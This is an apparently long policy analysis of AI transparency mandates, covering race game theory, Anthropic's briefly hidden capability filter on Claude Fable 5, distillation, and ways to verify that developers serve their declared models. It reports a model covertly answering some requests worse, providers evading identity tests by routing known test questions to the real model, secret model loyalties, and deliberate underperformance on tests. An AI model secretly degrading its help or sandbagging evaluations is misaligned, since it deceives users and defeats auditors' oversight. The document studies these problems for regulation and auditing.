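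Limiting outgoing data to about one megabyte per second would protect a model's weights while still letting code and reports, which are much smaller, out quickly. People would bid for this capacity in a continuous auction, and a free public database would receive a copy of everything sent. If the weights filled 10 terabytes, a thief using the entire allowance would need about 116 days to remove them, and all the stolen data would appear in the database.

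Finished weights would travel over a separate, faster link to the inference data centres, which run approved models for customers and release only the models' outputs. AI systems that do AI research would stay in the research data centres. Outsiders could rent computing power there and experiment on half-trained models, as the company's own researchers do.

Mandated sharing would give outsiders far more information than hosted access does. They could follow each step of a model's training, which would make it much harder for a developer to hide a secret loyalty. A METR staff member's post on Planned Obsolescence describes how little evaluators can ask for now. They had to justify each question to companies in advance and could not simply ask a company to describe its training process in detail. A friend of the staff member compared this to checking a building's security without blueprints,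 by asking whether the owner knows of any unlocked doors.

Publication might also discourage some safety work. A company that can't hide an embarrassing test result may decide not to run the test.

The inference data centres could also give governments power through surveillance. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, objects that governments could read most of what people ask AI to do, since the plan reserves only a small amount of computing power for fully private use. In a society that runs on AI, that would be close to total surveillance. One of the plan's authors replied that the plan would still work with much more private use, and that surveillance would be worse under the realistic alternatives. The reply is fair, but the treaty would have no mechanism to stop a government from cutting back private use later.

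### How much would leak anyway

The plan compares total research transparency with three alternatives and estimates how much progress in algorithms, the methods for building and training models, would reach outsiders.

| Arrangement | Who would see new research | Algorithmic progress that would leak |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Anyone | About 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Researchers and auditors inside a secure site, who release redacted reports | About 47% |
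| Algorithmic security | Researchers and auditors who can't leave the site or send information out | About 14% |
| Shutdown | Nobody, because large-scale AI research stops | None, because there is no new progress |

These figures are very rough, and the people who estimated them say they are not security experts. Even full publication would not spread everything, because some progress consists of huge datasets that stay inside the company. Filtering would still let almost half escape, because researchers take ideas home in their heads. If the estimates are about right, full publication would leak only 20 percentage points more than filtering. Reducing leakage to 14% would mean confining some of the world's most sought-after engineers to a data centre.

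The paper recommends publication more to prevent bad regulation than to prevent secret projects. Without publication, officials deciding whether a new training method is safe would have to rely on the few experts with access, many of whom work for the companies under review.

### When sharing removes the motive to race

Both proposals rest on the claim that developers will invest less in a race if they have to share the results. A simple game with made-up numbers shows when that is true.

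Two developers each decide whether to invest 4 in automating AI research. The result is worth 6 to each developer that can use it. If only one developer can use it, that developer also takes 5 from its rival, for example by winning its customers. Without sharing, a sole investor gains 6 + 5 − 4 = 7 and its rival loses 5. Where only one developer invests, the table lists the investor's payoff first.

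| | Both invest | One invests | Neither invests | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use worth 6, no sharing | 2 each | 7 and −5 | 0 each | Both invest |
| Use worth 6, sharing | 2 each | 2 and 6 | 0 each | One invests |
| Use worth 3, no sharing | −1 each | 4 and −5 | 0 each | Both invest |
| Use worth 3, sharing | −1 each | −1 and 3 | 0 each | Neither invests |

When use is worth 6, sharing doesn't stop the research. One developer still invests, because 6 exceeds the cost of 4, and the other gets the result free. Each would prefer the other to pay, which could cause some delay. If both chose at random, with odds that neither could gain by changing alone, each would invest a third of the time, and neither would invest 44% of the time.

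When use is worth only 3, both developers invest without sharing even though both end up worse off than if neither had. Each is paying to avoid losing 5. Sharing removes that danger, and then neither invests. In general, if use is worth v, the investment costs c and a sole user takes s from its rival, sharing stops the investment completely only when:

v < c < v + s

Sharing stops research that developers do only because of rivalry. Research on AI that reasons in numbers no person can read may be an example. Many AI researchers would regret losing the ability to read a model's reasoning, but each company has a reason to explore such designs in case a competitor does. If companies could see that no competitor was trying, or could immediately copy any that did, each would have little to gain by starting.

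Coding models are different because customers pay a great deal for them. The proponent of internal model transparency accepts this but says transparency would weaken only one of several motives. History also suggests that publication alone doesn't stop investment. In 2017 Google published the transformer, the design on which OpenAI and Anthropic built their models, and all three companies went on to spend heavily on AI. For a product that sells this well, sharing would probably reduce duplicated work while at least one developer still pressed ahead.

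### What rivals would pay

The price of access could undo the mandate. In the game where using the tool is worth 3, a rival without it would pay up to 8 for access, because it would gain 3 and avoid losing 5. Suppose the law lets the investor charge a fee. If the fee is below 1, nobody invests, as with free sharing. If it is between 1 and 4, one developer invests and sells access to the other. If it is above 4, building is better than buying, so both invest, as they would without a mandate.

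A developer required to share its model could obey the law and still keep the race going by charging rivals a high price. A price cap close to the cost of running the model would prevent this, although someone would have to work out that cost, as courts and regulators have had to do in other industries. Tight limits on rivals' use of the model would have much the same effect as a high price, so the law would need to cover those too.

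### A model of the whole race

The economist Li Gan reaches a stronger result in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026). In this model, developers compete for a commercial prize, while each one's research adds to the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy everyone's business. Delay can lower the risk by giving safety research more time. A developer accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces the total hazard by at least:

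N·r + κ(N − 1)π

Here N is the number of developers, r is the monthly cost of waiting for income, κ measures how much arriving early improves the odds of winning the prize, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. With three developers, r at 0.25%, κ at 0.075 and π at 0.5, the threshold is about 8.3% a month, of which competition for the prize accounts for 7.5 percentage points. A rule that bound all the developers would use a threshold of r, or 0.25%.

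Publishing every finding immediately also lowers the threshold to r. No developer can get ahead, so the part with κ disappears. Each developer's research now speeds up everyone, so a developer can no longer ignore the share of the added risk that falls on the others, and N·r shrinks to r.

| | Computing power spent on research | Months from automated coding to AI better than top experts | Chance of catastrophe |
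|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| The same, with no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| A common rule, or immediate full publication | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

The direction of this result is more believable than its size. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and chose κ so that racing developers would spend half their computing power on research. The model leaves out income from customers along the way, which is what keeps one developer investing in the simpler game. A real company would be very unlikely to cut research to 0.06% of its computing power while customers were paying more for better models.

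Gan also argues that real publication would fall short of the ideal because findings come out late, developers keep some research private, and foreign rivals read the published work. Internal model transparency is far from the ideal because it shares a tool but leaves data and methods private. Total research transparency comes much closer, although a company with an exceptional private dataset could still get ahead.

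Letting companies see a rival's progress may help even if they can't copy it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two companies that can speed up or pause while safety research advances at a steady rate. Hiding internal models makes a mutual slowdown harder to sustain, because a company that cheats can build a bigger lead before the other notices. Transparency about internal models would remove most of that delay. However, when the risk of disaster is low, the companies race even if they can see each other's progress perfectly.

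Openness can also backfire. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), two companies must decide when to stop racing for good, and each would prefer to stop second. The sooner each can learn that the other has stopped, the less it loses by waiting for proof. Clark explains that when trust is moderate, a little more transparency can therefore destroy an agreement to stop early, though still faster news restores it. If the companies trust each other too little, they race until disaster.

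### Bringing laggards back into the race

The proponent of internal model transparency concedes that transparency would probably speed up AI progress at first, because companies that had fallen behind could compete again. A slowdown is also easier to arrange among a few companies than among many. In Gan's model, two racing developers use 11% of their computing power for research, three use 50%, and four use 95%. This raises the chance of catastrophe from 53% with two developers to 75% with three and 81% with four.

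Those figures assume that developers keep their findings private. If developers published everything immediately, extra developers would have no prize to compete for, so this objection is much more serious for internal model transparency than for total research transparency.

Companies that are less far behind might also take fewer risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people choose repeatedly between a safe move of 1 step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps that raised their own chance of a setback. Players tended to choose the unsafe move more often when they were behind, and there was a clearer tendency to choose it when their opponent had just done so. This is weak evidence about AI companies because the participants were not running large firms, the planned tests found nothing, and the effect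 of being behind came from a later analysis and was only borderline significant.

### Foreign developers

A rule for American developers alone would leave Chinese companies free to automate AI research without sharing it, while the United States gave up some of its lead. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo said he now thinks the United States should regulate at home first and then invite China to do the same. He argued that Chinese progress depends largely on American progress, so slowing the United States slows China too. This answers the objection only if the rule slows American research, and internal model transparency may speed it up in its early months.

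China might welcome a treaty that gave its companies the best American models, since followers gain most from sharing, but it might like *AI 2040* less. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* reports the view that China would plausibly accept equality with the United States but not a deal that kept it permanently behind. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* puts the American lead at perhaps eight months and doubts that Chinese leaders see themselves as losing.

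The same critique points out that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes once each country can see the other's research. In the plan's example, a Chinese company finds a way for AI to keep learning on the job, American experts call it dangerous, and the two presidents shout at each other until they agree to a ban. A co-author of the plan replied that arguing with full information would still be better than the present situation. That may be true, but a government asked to open its companies' research to its main rival will want to know what happens if the two sides can't agree.

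### Secret projects

Published algorithms would help anyone training AI in secret. The plan relies on such projects being short of computing power. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports an estimate that inspectors could trace 98.5% of existing chips. *Additional Research for Plan A* estimates that a capable Chinese effort could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without being detected. In a reply to critics, an author wrote that a secret project would have about a thirtieth of the computing power that leading developers had before the deal. He estimated a chance of around 10% that one would surpass top human experts undetected before 2040.

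The plan therefore slows the discovery of new algorithms and tries to get most of its progress from bigger training runs, which a secret project can't copy. This would fail if someone published even one method efficient enough to run on a few thousand chips. The plan assumes such leaps are rare, and past attempts to imitate the brain support that assumption.

A breakdown of the treaty looks more likely than a successful secret project. The same reply gave about a 50% chance that the deal would collapse or seriously weaken by 2040. Tom Davidson of Forethought warns that by then the world would have far more computing power for a renewed race. Under the proposal, each side would destroy the other's newer data centres if the deal failed, but the algorithms would still be known.

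### Resistance from the leading companies

Total research transparency would force the leading companies to give up trade secrets that are among their most valuable property. Planned Obsolescence calls it "a very tall order" and expects a more limited system based on outside auditors. Kokotajlo and his co-authors give their plan, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening.

The companies have agreed to much less than sharing their models or research. Anthropic's Dario Amodei and senior staff at OpenAI signed the open letter on pacing AI development, according to Willison, but the letter doesn't commit anyone to share anything. In September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on safety controls and audits. Gan notes that the accord contains no penalties and doesn't address the pace of their AI development.

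A law requiring internal model transparency would be easier to pass because companies would keep their methods and rivals would pay for access. The company with the best internal model would still object, but developers that expected to be second or third would have good reason to support the law, and most developers are not in the lead at any given time.

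## Whether AI that does AI research can be shared without speeding everyone up

Developers in second and third place would want the leader's model mainly for AI research, which is also the hardest ability to share safely. Withholding that ability increases the leader's lead, while sharing it lets every recipient, including those with poor safeguards, build stronger models sooner. A mandate could avoid this choice if developers could give outsiders a model's help with medicine, law and ordinary software but not with building the next frontier model. Anthropic tried this with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

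### The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

When Fable 5's filters flag a request about hacking or biology, an older model answers and the user sees a notice. The June 9 system card said that Fable itself would answer requests about frontier model development, such as designing AI chips or building the infrastructure that spreads training over many chips, but that it would answer them less well without the user knowing.

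Anthropic has since replaced that passage, but Willison (2026) quotes it in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. The methods included rewriting the user's prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity while it worked, and retraining a small share of its weights. Anthropic expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

Anthropic was worried about helping developers with weaker safeguards. It also cited the risk of speeding up AI development as a whole, though it was unsure how serious that risk was. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but a technical block also applies to people who ignore the terms.

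A hidden block is harder to get around than a visible one because people can't tell when rephrasing a request has worked. But honest users can't report a mistake they never see, and they have reason to doubt every answer. A safety researcher comparing two training methods might reject the better one because the safeguard had weakened the code for it. Anthropic had also deliberately built a mild version of "undermining R&D within other high-resource AI developers", which the same system card listed among the ways a misaligned model, one with goals its developer didn't intend, could do serious harm.

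Critics objected within hours, according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026). Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, called the policy "anti-science". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said it greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety was "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, complained that the block would hinder people who build AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease. Futurism reported that the research firm SemiAnalysis said the filters were already catching its work on running models efficiently. *Claude Fable 5 curbs* (Constantin, 2026) described the restrictions as aimed at Chinese laboratories, although the fiercest backlash came from Western researchers.

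*Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, from Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, accepted the visible filters for hacking and biology as consistent, if frustrating, and asked why AI research did not get a visible filter too. It described the hidden restriction as a way to entrench Anthropic's market position. A review of the system card, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, argued, however, that Anthropic may legitimately refuse to help others build frontier models, whether its motive is competition, safety or both. The review still called the secrecy a serious mistake.

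Anthropic sees a commercial advantage in this kind of research. In a November video for investors, which Willison (2026) transcribed, co-founder Tom Brown described "compute multipliers", discoveries that let the company train the same model with less computing power. With a fourfold multiplier, 25 units of computing power do the work of 100, and each new multiplier adds to the effect of earlier ones. Brown called them a hard-to-replicate competitive advantage and expected Claude to eventually discover them by itself. A company selling shares will naturally stress its advantages, so the video doesn't show that the safety concern was insincere.

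Anthropic found that AI had not doubled the company's rate of progress, which raises another question about the safety case for withholding the model. If the model hardly speeds up research, withholding it protects little. But the finding doesn't rule out a smaller speed-up, such as 1.5 times, which would still be well worth denying to a careless rival.

Anthropic apologised on June 10, saying, "We made the wrong tradeoff." It made the safeguard visible, so flagged requests now went to Claude Opus 4.8 with a notice. It also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the filter. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category of refusals.

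### The rule in current models

Anthropic has kept the restriction and extended it to another model line. Its help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, which also covers Fable 5.1, describes a "narrow set" of blocked tasks, including distributed training infrastructure, chip design, and writing kernels (the low-level programs that run calculations on a chip) for certain non-standard chips. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Claude Opus 5.5 has a similar filter and hands blocked requests to Opus 5, which has no such filter.

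The introduction to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) mentions safeguards only for cybersecurity and biology. This is only weak evidence that the AI research filter is gone, because the launch post for Fable 5 didn't mention the filter either.

The filter looks more like a competition rule in the technical documentation than it did in the system card. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes the biology category in terms of possible harm, but the AI research category as help with "competing AI models", which the company's commercial terms restrict. That description covers careful competitors as well as reckless ones. According to the documentation, harmless machine learning work can also trigger the filter.

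Anthropic charges customers for requests that the AI research filter blocks before any answer appears, to discourage coordinated attempts to defeat the filter. The company says this category has among the fewest false positives, but it also charges for requests blocked by mistake, such as those from a student mistaken for a competitor.

Users blocked by the filter still get help from an older model, so the filter works partly as a delay. Opus 5 improves on Opus 4.8 "across the board" and will help with frontier development. Outsiders' tools for AI research therefore improve with new releases but remain behind those Anthropic's staff can use.

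### Jeremy Howard's reverse proposal

Jeremy Howard, who heads the nonprofit research group Fast AI, proposed the opposite arrangement on June 10. The developer with the top-ranked model would agree not to use it for frontier AI research, while everyone else could. He wrote that the frontier "by definition" would not advance and that power would become less concentrated. Howard doesn't want to slow AI down, but he argued that a company calling for a slowdown while holding the best model should start by restraining itself.

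A calculation with made-up numbers shows how the arrangements differ. Suppose the leader is six months of ordinary progress ahead of its rival. Its best model doubles the speed of research, while the older models everyone can buy multiply it by 1.5. A dangerous model, perhaps one that could replace human AI researchers, is 12 months of ordinary progress away for the leader and therefore 18 for the rival.

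| Who may use the leader's best model for AI research | Leader's lead after six months, in months of ordinary progress | When the leader builds the dangerous model | When the rival does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the leader | 9 | Month 6 | Month 12 |
| Everyone | 6 | Month 6 | Month 9 |
| Everyone except the leader | 3 | Month 8 | Month 9 |
| Nobody | 6 | Month 8 | Month 12 |

Anthropic's filter comes closest to letting only the leader use the model. In this calculation, opening the model to everyone doesn't make the first dangerous model arrive sooner, but the rival builds its own three months earlier, so the leader has sole possession for three months instead of six. People who fear exclusive control would welcome the shorter lead, but those who worry about careless developers would rather the rival took longer. In practice, sharing could also make the first dangerous model arrive sooner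 if the leader hurried because its rival was closer, or if the leader learned from the rival's discoveries.

Howard's rule cuts the lead most and delays the leader by two months, but the frontier still advances. The leader continues with older tools, and the rival, working at double speed, would catch up after 12 months. After that, each company could use the other's model, which would be about as good as its own, and both could work at double speed. The rule therefore slows the field only while one developer is clearly ahead. When Anthropic and OpenAI are roughly level, as they were in November 2026, Anthropic could stop using Fable for research and switch to GPT-6.2 Astra with little loss, provided OpenAI allowed it. The rule looks much better as a way to stop one company from pulling ahead than as a way to slow the whole field.

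The rule would also penalise a developer for being first, so a company might hide its best model from the rankings or keep its published scores just below a competitor's. To prevent that, the rule would have to cover unreleased models, and someone would have to monitor which models the leading developer's researchers used.

The slowest arrangement bars everyone from using the best model for AI research. The AI Futures Project's nine-month rule comes close to this and would require similar supervision at every developer.

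### Where AI research meets ordinary programming

All of these rules except open access require a way to tell AI research from other work. Much of that research is ordinary software engineering, such as cleaning data, fixing bugs, running experiments and plotting results. A rival can also split a project into small requests, none of which mentions a frontier model. A filter broad enough to catch all of these requests would also block many of Fable's ordinary programming customers.

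Anthropic chose narrow targets instead. Its limit on kernels applies to certain non-standard chips, presumably because many harmless users program the common ones. Even narrow targets can matter. Brown said in the investor video that getting Claude to run on a new family of chips used to take dozens of engineers months, but with Mythos it took three days and almost no human help. A competitor blocked from using Fable for such a job would need a weaker model or more engineers. But it could still use Fable for much of the rest of its research, so the filter probably removes only part of the speed-up.

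False positives are hard to avoid because the targeted requests are so rare. Suppose that 300 of every million requests concern frontier model development, in line with Anthropic's estimate of 0.03%. A filter that catches all 300 but wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others would also block about 1,000 unrelated requests, so more than three quarters of the blocked requests would be mistakes. To get that share down to half, the filter could wrongly flag only about 3 in 10,000 unrelated requests.

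Many of those mistakes would probably affect safety researchers. Someone studying whether a model can conceal a secret loyalty may need to train one that does, using much the same code as a company building a product. Their requests may look alike, since the difference lies in who is asking and how much computing power they have.

### Distillation

A filter on AI research requests also does little to prevent distillation, because a company can train its own model on answers to permitted questions. For example, training on Fable's solutions to ordinary programming problems makes the model better at programming, and therefore more useful for AI research.

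Fable 5.2 costs $40 per million tokens (word fragments) of output, so a rival could buy 300,000 answers of 10,000 tokens each for $120,000. A frontier training run costs about $1 billion. The rival would also need a reasonably good model to start from and the computing power to retrain it.

Anthropic therefore tries to detect large-scale copying and protects the reasoning a model produces before it answers. Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 reject attempts to extract this reasoning, rather than passing the request to an older model. Interconnects suggests that such reasoning is unusually effective training material, and that developers can't completely stop it from leaking without making their models less intelligent. This is an outsider's hypothesis, but it would explain why Anthropic hasn't stopped distillation despite objecting to it so strongly.

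Anthropic also warns that a distilled model can inherit the original model's abilities without its safeguards. The company now restricts the transfer of sessions or reasoning from its advanced models to less capable ones with weaker protection.

It is unclear how much distillation narrows the gap between developers. Open-weight models lag closed ones by four months on average, but that lag also reflects the open-weight developers' own research, published methods and access to chips. Distillation alone will usually bring a model closer to its teacher without taking it much beyond, so it should shrink a lead more than it advances the frontier.

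Distillation complicates a mandate because the original developer can cut off hosted access but can't withdraw a model that a rival has already trained on the hosted model's answers. A law could let rivals use the hosted model for AI research but forbid distillation. However, AI companies routinely use models to generate training data for the next ones, so the law would have to define when ordinary research becomes copying.

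### Access for auditors and safety researchers

A law could instead give full access to people who would examine models but not build competing ones. They need full access because a filtered model gives misleading test results. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable refused nearly all the biology and cybersecurity questions from Vals AI, a testing firm. The firm published one set of scores that included answers from the older model, Opus, and another that counted every refusal as a failure. On a separate test made up of long tasks, Fable refused about 35%, sometimes switching to Opus partway through. An auditor who used the public version to measure skill at AI research could likewise end up measuring Opus.

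Anthropic already gives some outside evaluators versions of its models without harmlessness training, according to its system card for Fable 5.1, and METR has tested the models' ability to do AI research. But these evaluators work by agreement with the company before a release. For longer projects, Anthropic's help page for Opus 5 and 5.5 directs blocked security professionals and life scientists to programmes where they can apply for fuller access, but offers no equivalent for blocked AI researchers.

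An equivalent programme could let approved researchers use the unfiltered model on logged computers with a fixed budget for experiments. If the budget were 10^23 operations, a thousandth of California's threshold for a frontier model, a group could train 100 small models using 10^21 operations each. It could plant secret loyalties in some of the models and test ways to detect those loyalties, but it couldn't train a frontier model. The logs would help reveal whether someone was building a large-scale training system instead.

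The budget would work only for groups without large data centres of their own. A rival developer could export code written with the model's help and run it on its own chips, so the scheme would have to exclude rivals or review the work they export.

Sharing would still speed up AI development somewhat. In small experiments, researchers might discover a method that cuts the compute needed for training to a quarter, and remember how it works. If it also worked at full scale, it would reduce the cost of a $1 billion training run to $250 million. Reviewing papers before publication could slow the spread of such discoveries, but it would also delay safety findings and let the reviewer suppress embarrassing ones. A programme for a few dozen groups would leak less than one for Kokotajlo's ten thousand researchers, but fewer people would be looking for hidden dangers.

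Such groups could tell a legislature whether a developer's claims about its AI were true, and perhaps whether the model had a secret loyalty. But they couldn't give the legislature an equally capable model on a thousandth of a frontier budget.

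## Checking that a developer shares its best model

A legislature with access to a developer's model would see only a model name and the text returned. *One Token Is Enough* (2026), a paper on recognising models from very short answers, points out that neither proves which model wrote the text. A developer could evade a sharing mandate by serving a weaker model under the declared name, or by leaving its best model off the declaration. It could also serve the right model, but with slower responses, fewer tools and more refusals than its own staff get.

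A regulator would therefore need to check three things:

- **Identity:** does the developer serve the model it declared?
- **Completeness:** does it use a better model that it did not declare?
- **Parity:** do outsiders get the same speed, tools, safeguards and context length (the amount of text a model can take in at once) as insiders?

Identity has attracted the most research, because people who buy AI through resellers already risk getting a different model from the one they paid for. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, found 17 unofficial resellers whose services appeared in 187 research papers. They tested 24 models sold by three of these resellers, and 11 failed an identity check. On medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% when bought from Google and about 37% from the resellers. Anonymous resellers have less to lose than Anthropic or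 Google, but customers can't see which model either kind of service is running.

### From a fingerprint to an attested machine

A developer can make a fingerprint of a model by running its weights through a hash function, a public formula that turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing a single weight changes the string completely, and nobody can work backwards from the string to the weights. The developer would give the string to the regulator when it declared the model. Later, an auditor in the data centre would hash the file on the servers and compare the two strings.

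A matching hash proves that the right file is on the server, but the developer could still be using a different file to answer customers. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes a smaller version of this problem. Current systems check the weights on an ordinary processor and then move them to the AI chips, so someone could swap them in between. The paper proposes hashing the weights on the chips that run the model.

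Fingerprints also change for innocent reasons. Developers often quantize their models, which means storing the weights with fewer digits, to save money. A quantized model behaves almost identically to the original but has a new fingerprint, so the regulator would need to register every version in use.

Hardware attestation connects the fingerprint to the program that is running:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into the hardware.
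2. When the machine starts, the hardware hashes the software it loads. That software then hashes the weights.
3. The hardware signs a report of what it measured.
4. A customer or auditor checks the signature against the manufacturer's records, and the hashes against the declared ones.
5. The customer's computer then sends its request over an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected part of the machine.

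Without the last step, a developer could show auditors a machine running the registered software and send customers to a different one. The registered software would also have to include any filters and hidden instructions, since these can weaken a model without changing its weights.

Protected computing has improved quickly. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) named scale as the main limitation, because protected computing did not yet work across several AI chips. By August, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) described machines that encrypt the links between their chips and attest the whole arrangement. Protection slows a busy server only slightly. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) ran a small model on one chip and found that protection reduced its output by less than 3% with 64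 simultaneous requests, but by about 15% with only one.

In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) surveyed Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon Bedrock in September and found that none offered attested use of a model through its ordinary service. Ansari attributes this to the companies' product decisions rather than missing technology, and thinks they could comply with a legal requirement within two or three years.

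Attestation is also less effective against whoever owns the data center. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) says it would probably not withstand sophisticated attackers with unrestricted physical access to the machines. A large AI company and its cloud provider fit that description fairly well. The paper adds that this security may still be enough for domestic regulation, because a company would struggle to hide a major effort to defeat the checks. A government running its own frontier project could hide such an effort more easily, and Ansari rates no mechanism in the survey as adequate against a state.

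A mathematical proof that the declared model produced an answer would remove the need to trust hardware, but such proofs are still far too slow for frontier models. One 2022 system took 41 minutes to prove a single prediction by a tiny image model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) proposes checking a few randomly chosen parts of the computation against the registered weights. This would give the customer a high chance, but not certainty, of catching a server that ran another model.

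### Comparing answers

Without attestation, an outsider can only compare a service's answers with answers known to come from the declared model. The test has to compare how often each kind of answer appears rather than look for exact matches, because even the same model often produces differently worded answers on different machines.

In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) gave a model 25 excerpts from Wikipedia, collected about ten continuations of each, and counted how often two continuations had the same word fragment in the same position. The service's model probably differs from the reference model if the answers within each set resemble one another more than they resemble those in the other set. The test typically caught changes such as quantization and hidden watermarks about three times in four (median power 77.4%).

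Gao and colleagues' test caught every swap between unrelated models, but only 75% of swaps between Llama 3.1's 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter versions. This is worrying because a developer trying to cheat would probably serve a smaller relative of the declared model. They also tested 31 commercial services that sold Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, for less than $1 a test. Eleven produced outputs that differed from those of the weights Meta had published.

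Cai and colleagues then examined how a dishonest provider could evade such tests. When a provider sent a fifth of requests to a quantized version of the model, the test flagged it about as rarely as an honest provider. Programs trained to recognise a model's writing style did no better than chance at telling quantized models from the originals. A provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model. Cai and colleagues concluded that no software test was reliable against a provider determined to cheat.

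Newer tests are cheaper and more sensitive. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) use five simple prompts that ask a model to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. Each model picks some options more often than others, much as people asked for a random number tend to choose seven. They asked each question 50 times and tried all 240 ways of substituting one of 16 current models for another. For the four models they studied most closely, the test was right more than 99.5% of the time and cost under five cents. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, instead looks for individual answers that the declared model would be unlikely to give. It can detect a provider that substitutes only a small share of answers, which partly closes the gap that Cai and colleagues found.

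These tests need a trusted source of reference answers, and for most models Miao and colleagues used the developer's official service. Under a sharing mandate, the developer is the party being checked, so an auditor would have to collect the reference answers from the version the developer's own staff use. Miao and colleagues also found that a change in settings can trigger an alarm even when the model is the same, so a public version with extra safeguards might fail the test even if the developer had shared its best model.

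An auditor working inside the company, with access to the weights, could use a stronger method that outsiders can't apply to a closed model. *DiFR* (2025) reruns a request and checks whether the declared model would have given that answer, allowing for small differences between machines. The auditor should choose the requests at random after customers have received their answers, so that the developer can't know in advance which ones will be checked. If the developer had used a different model for 1% of answers, checking a random sample of 300 would reveal this about 95% of the time. This assumes that the check detects every substituted answer in the sample, and that enough customers agree to share their requests.

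The answers used for this check should come from customers, because the company could rewrite its own logs. Some methods ask the provider to send a compressed record of the model's internal activity with each answer. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider could generate the answer some other way, then run it through the declared model to produce a matching record.

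### How many trials a capability test needs

Comparing two models' answers can show that the models differ without showing which is better. If the public and internal versions differ for legitimate reasons, the regulator needs to know whether the public one is worse at useful work, and testing that takes many more trials.

Suppose the internal version completes 70% of a set of tasks and the regulator wants to detect a public version that completes 60%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance (80% power) of detecting a real difference. The number of independent trials needed for each version is approximately:

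n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level, and 0.84 comes from the 80% power. With success rates of 0.7 and 0.6, n is about 353.

| Internal version | Public version | Trials needed for each |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 60% | 353 |
| 70% | 65% | about 1,370 |
| 70% | 68% | about 8,380 |
| 70% | 69% | about 33,200 |

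Halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the number of trials needed, because the formula divides by the square of the difference. If each trial were a long programming task that cost $10 to run, detecting a 10-point reduction would cost about $7,000 and detecting a 2-point one about $168,000. Giving both versions the same tasks usually lowers these numbers somewhat. Repeating one task 353 times would not be enough, because it would show only how the versions differ on that task.

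A developer could also weaken the model in only one subject. Suppose a test covers 50 subjects equally and the public version's success rate in chip design falls from 70% to 20%. The overall score drops by only one point, which takes about 33,200 trials per version to detect. A test of chip design alone would probably detect the problem with 20 trials per version, but the regulator would have to know where to look. If it tested all 50 subjects separately at the 5% level, it would get two or three false alarms on average from an honest developer. Anthropic estimated that Fable 5's original hidden safeguard would have affected only about one in 3,300 requests.

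A regulator would do better to focus its testing on a few subjects that matter for exclusive control, such as AI research and hacking. Models may underperform in tests, but the AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by retraining a model on the tested tasks and searching company records for signs that someone had trained it to do badly.

### Looking for an undeclared model

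Suppose a developer honestly serves model A while a few of its researchers use a better model, B, on separate machines. A would give the same answers if B did not exist, so auditors cannot detect B by testing A and have to examine the company instead.

Auditors could start with computing records, because training a frontier model is hard to hide in them. A company with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If auditors matched 97% of those hours to recorded jobs, about 2.2 million would remain unexplained. At 10^15 useful operations a second per chip, the unexplained hours would allow 7.8 × 10^24 operations a month. A secret training run at that rate would take more than a year to reach California's threshold of 10^26 operations. Auditors would probably notice a run that started from scratch and reached the threshold sooner.

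Auditors could more easily miss a secret improvement to an existing model. Retraining the declared model with 10^24 operations would fit into four days of those unexplained hours. Running the improved model for a handful of executives might take 300 chips, or 0.3% of the total. Auditors would therefore need to see what the recorded jobs did as well as how long they ran. If the company rents chips, auditors could also compare its records with the cloud provider's bills.

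Charnock and colleagues suggest another useful figure, the share of a company's internal AI use that goes to internal models. If a company declared that its public model was its best but sent 80% of its staff's requests to an internal one, auditors could ask whether the internal model was better. Charnock and colleagues also want companies to disclose how internal models relate to public ones and roughly how many employees can use them. California's law does not explicitly require its quarterly summaries to include any of this.

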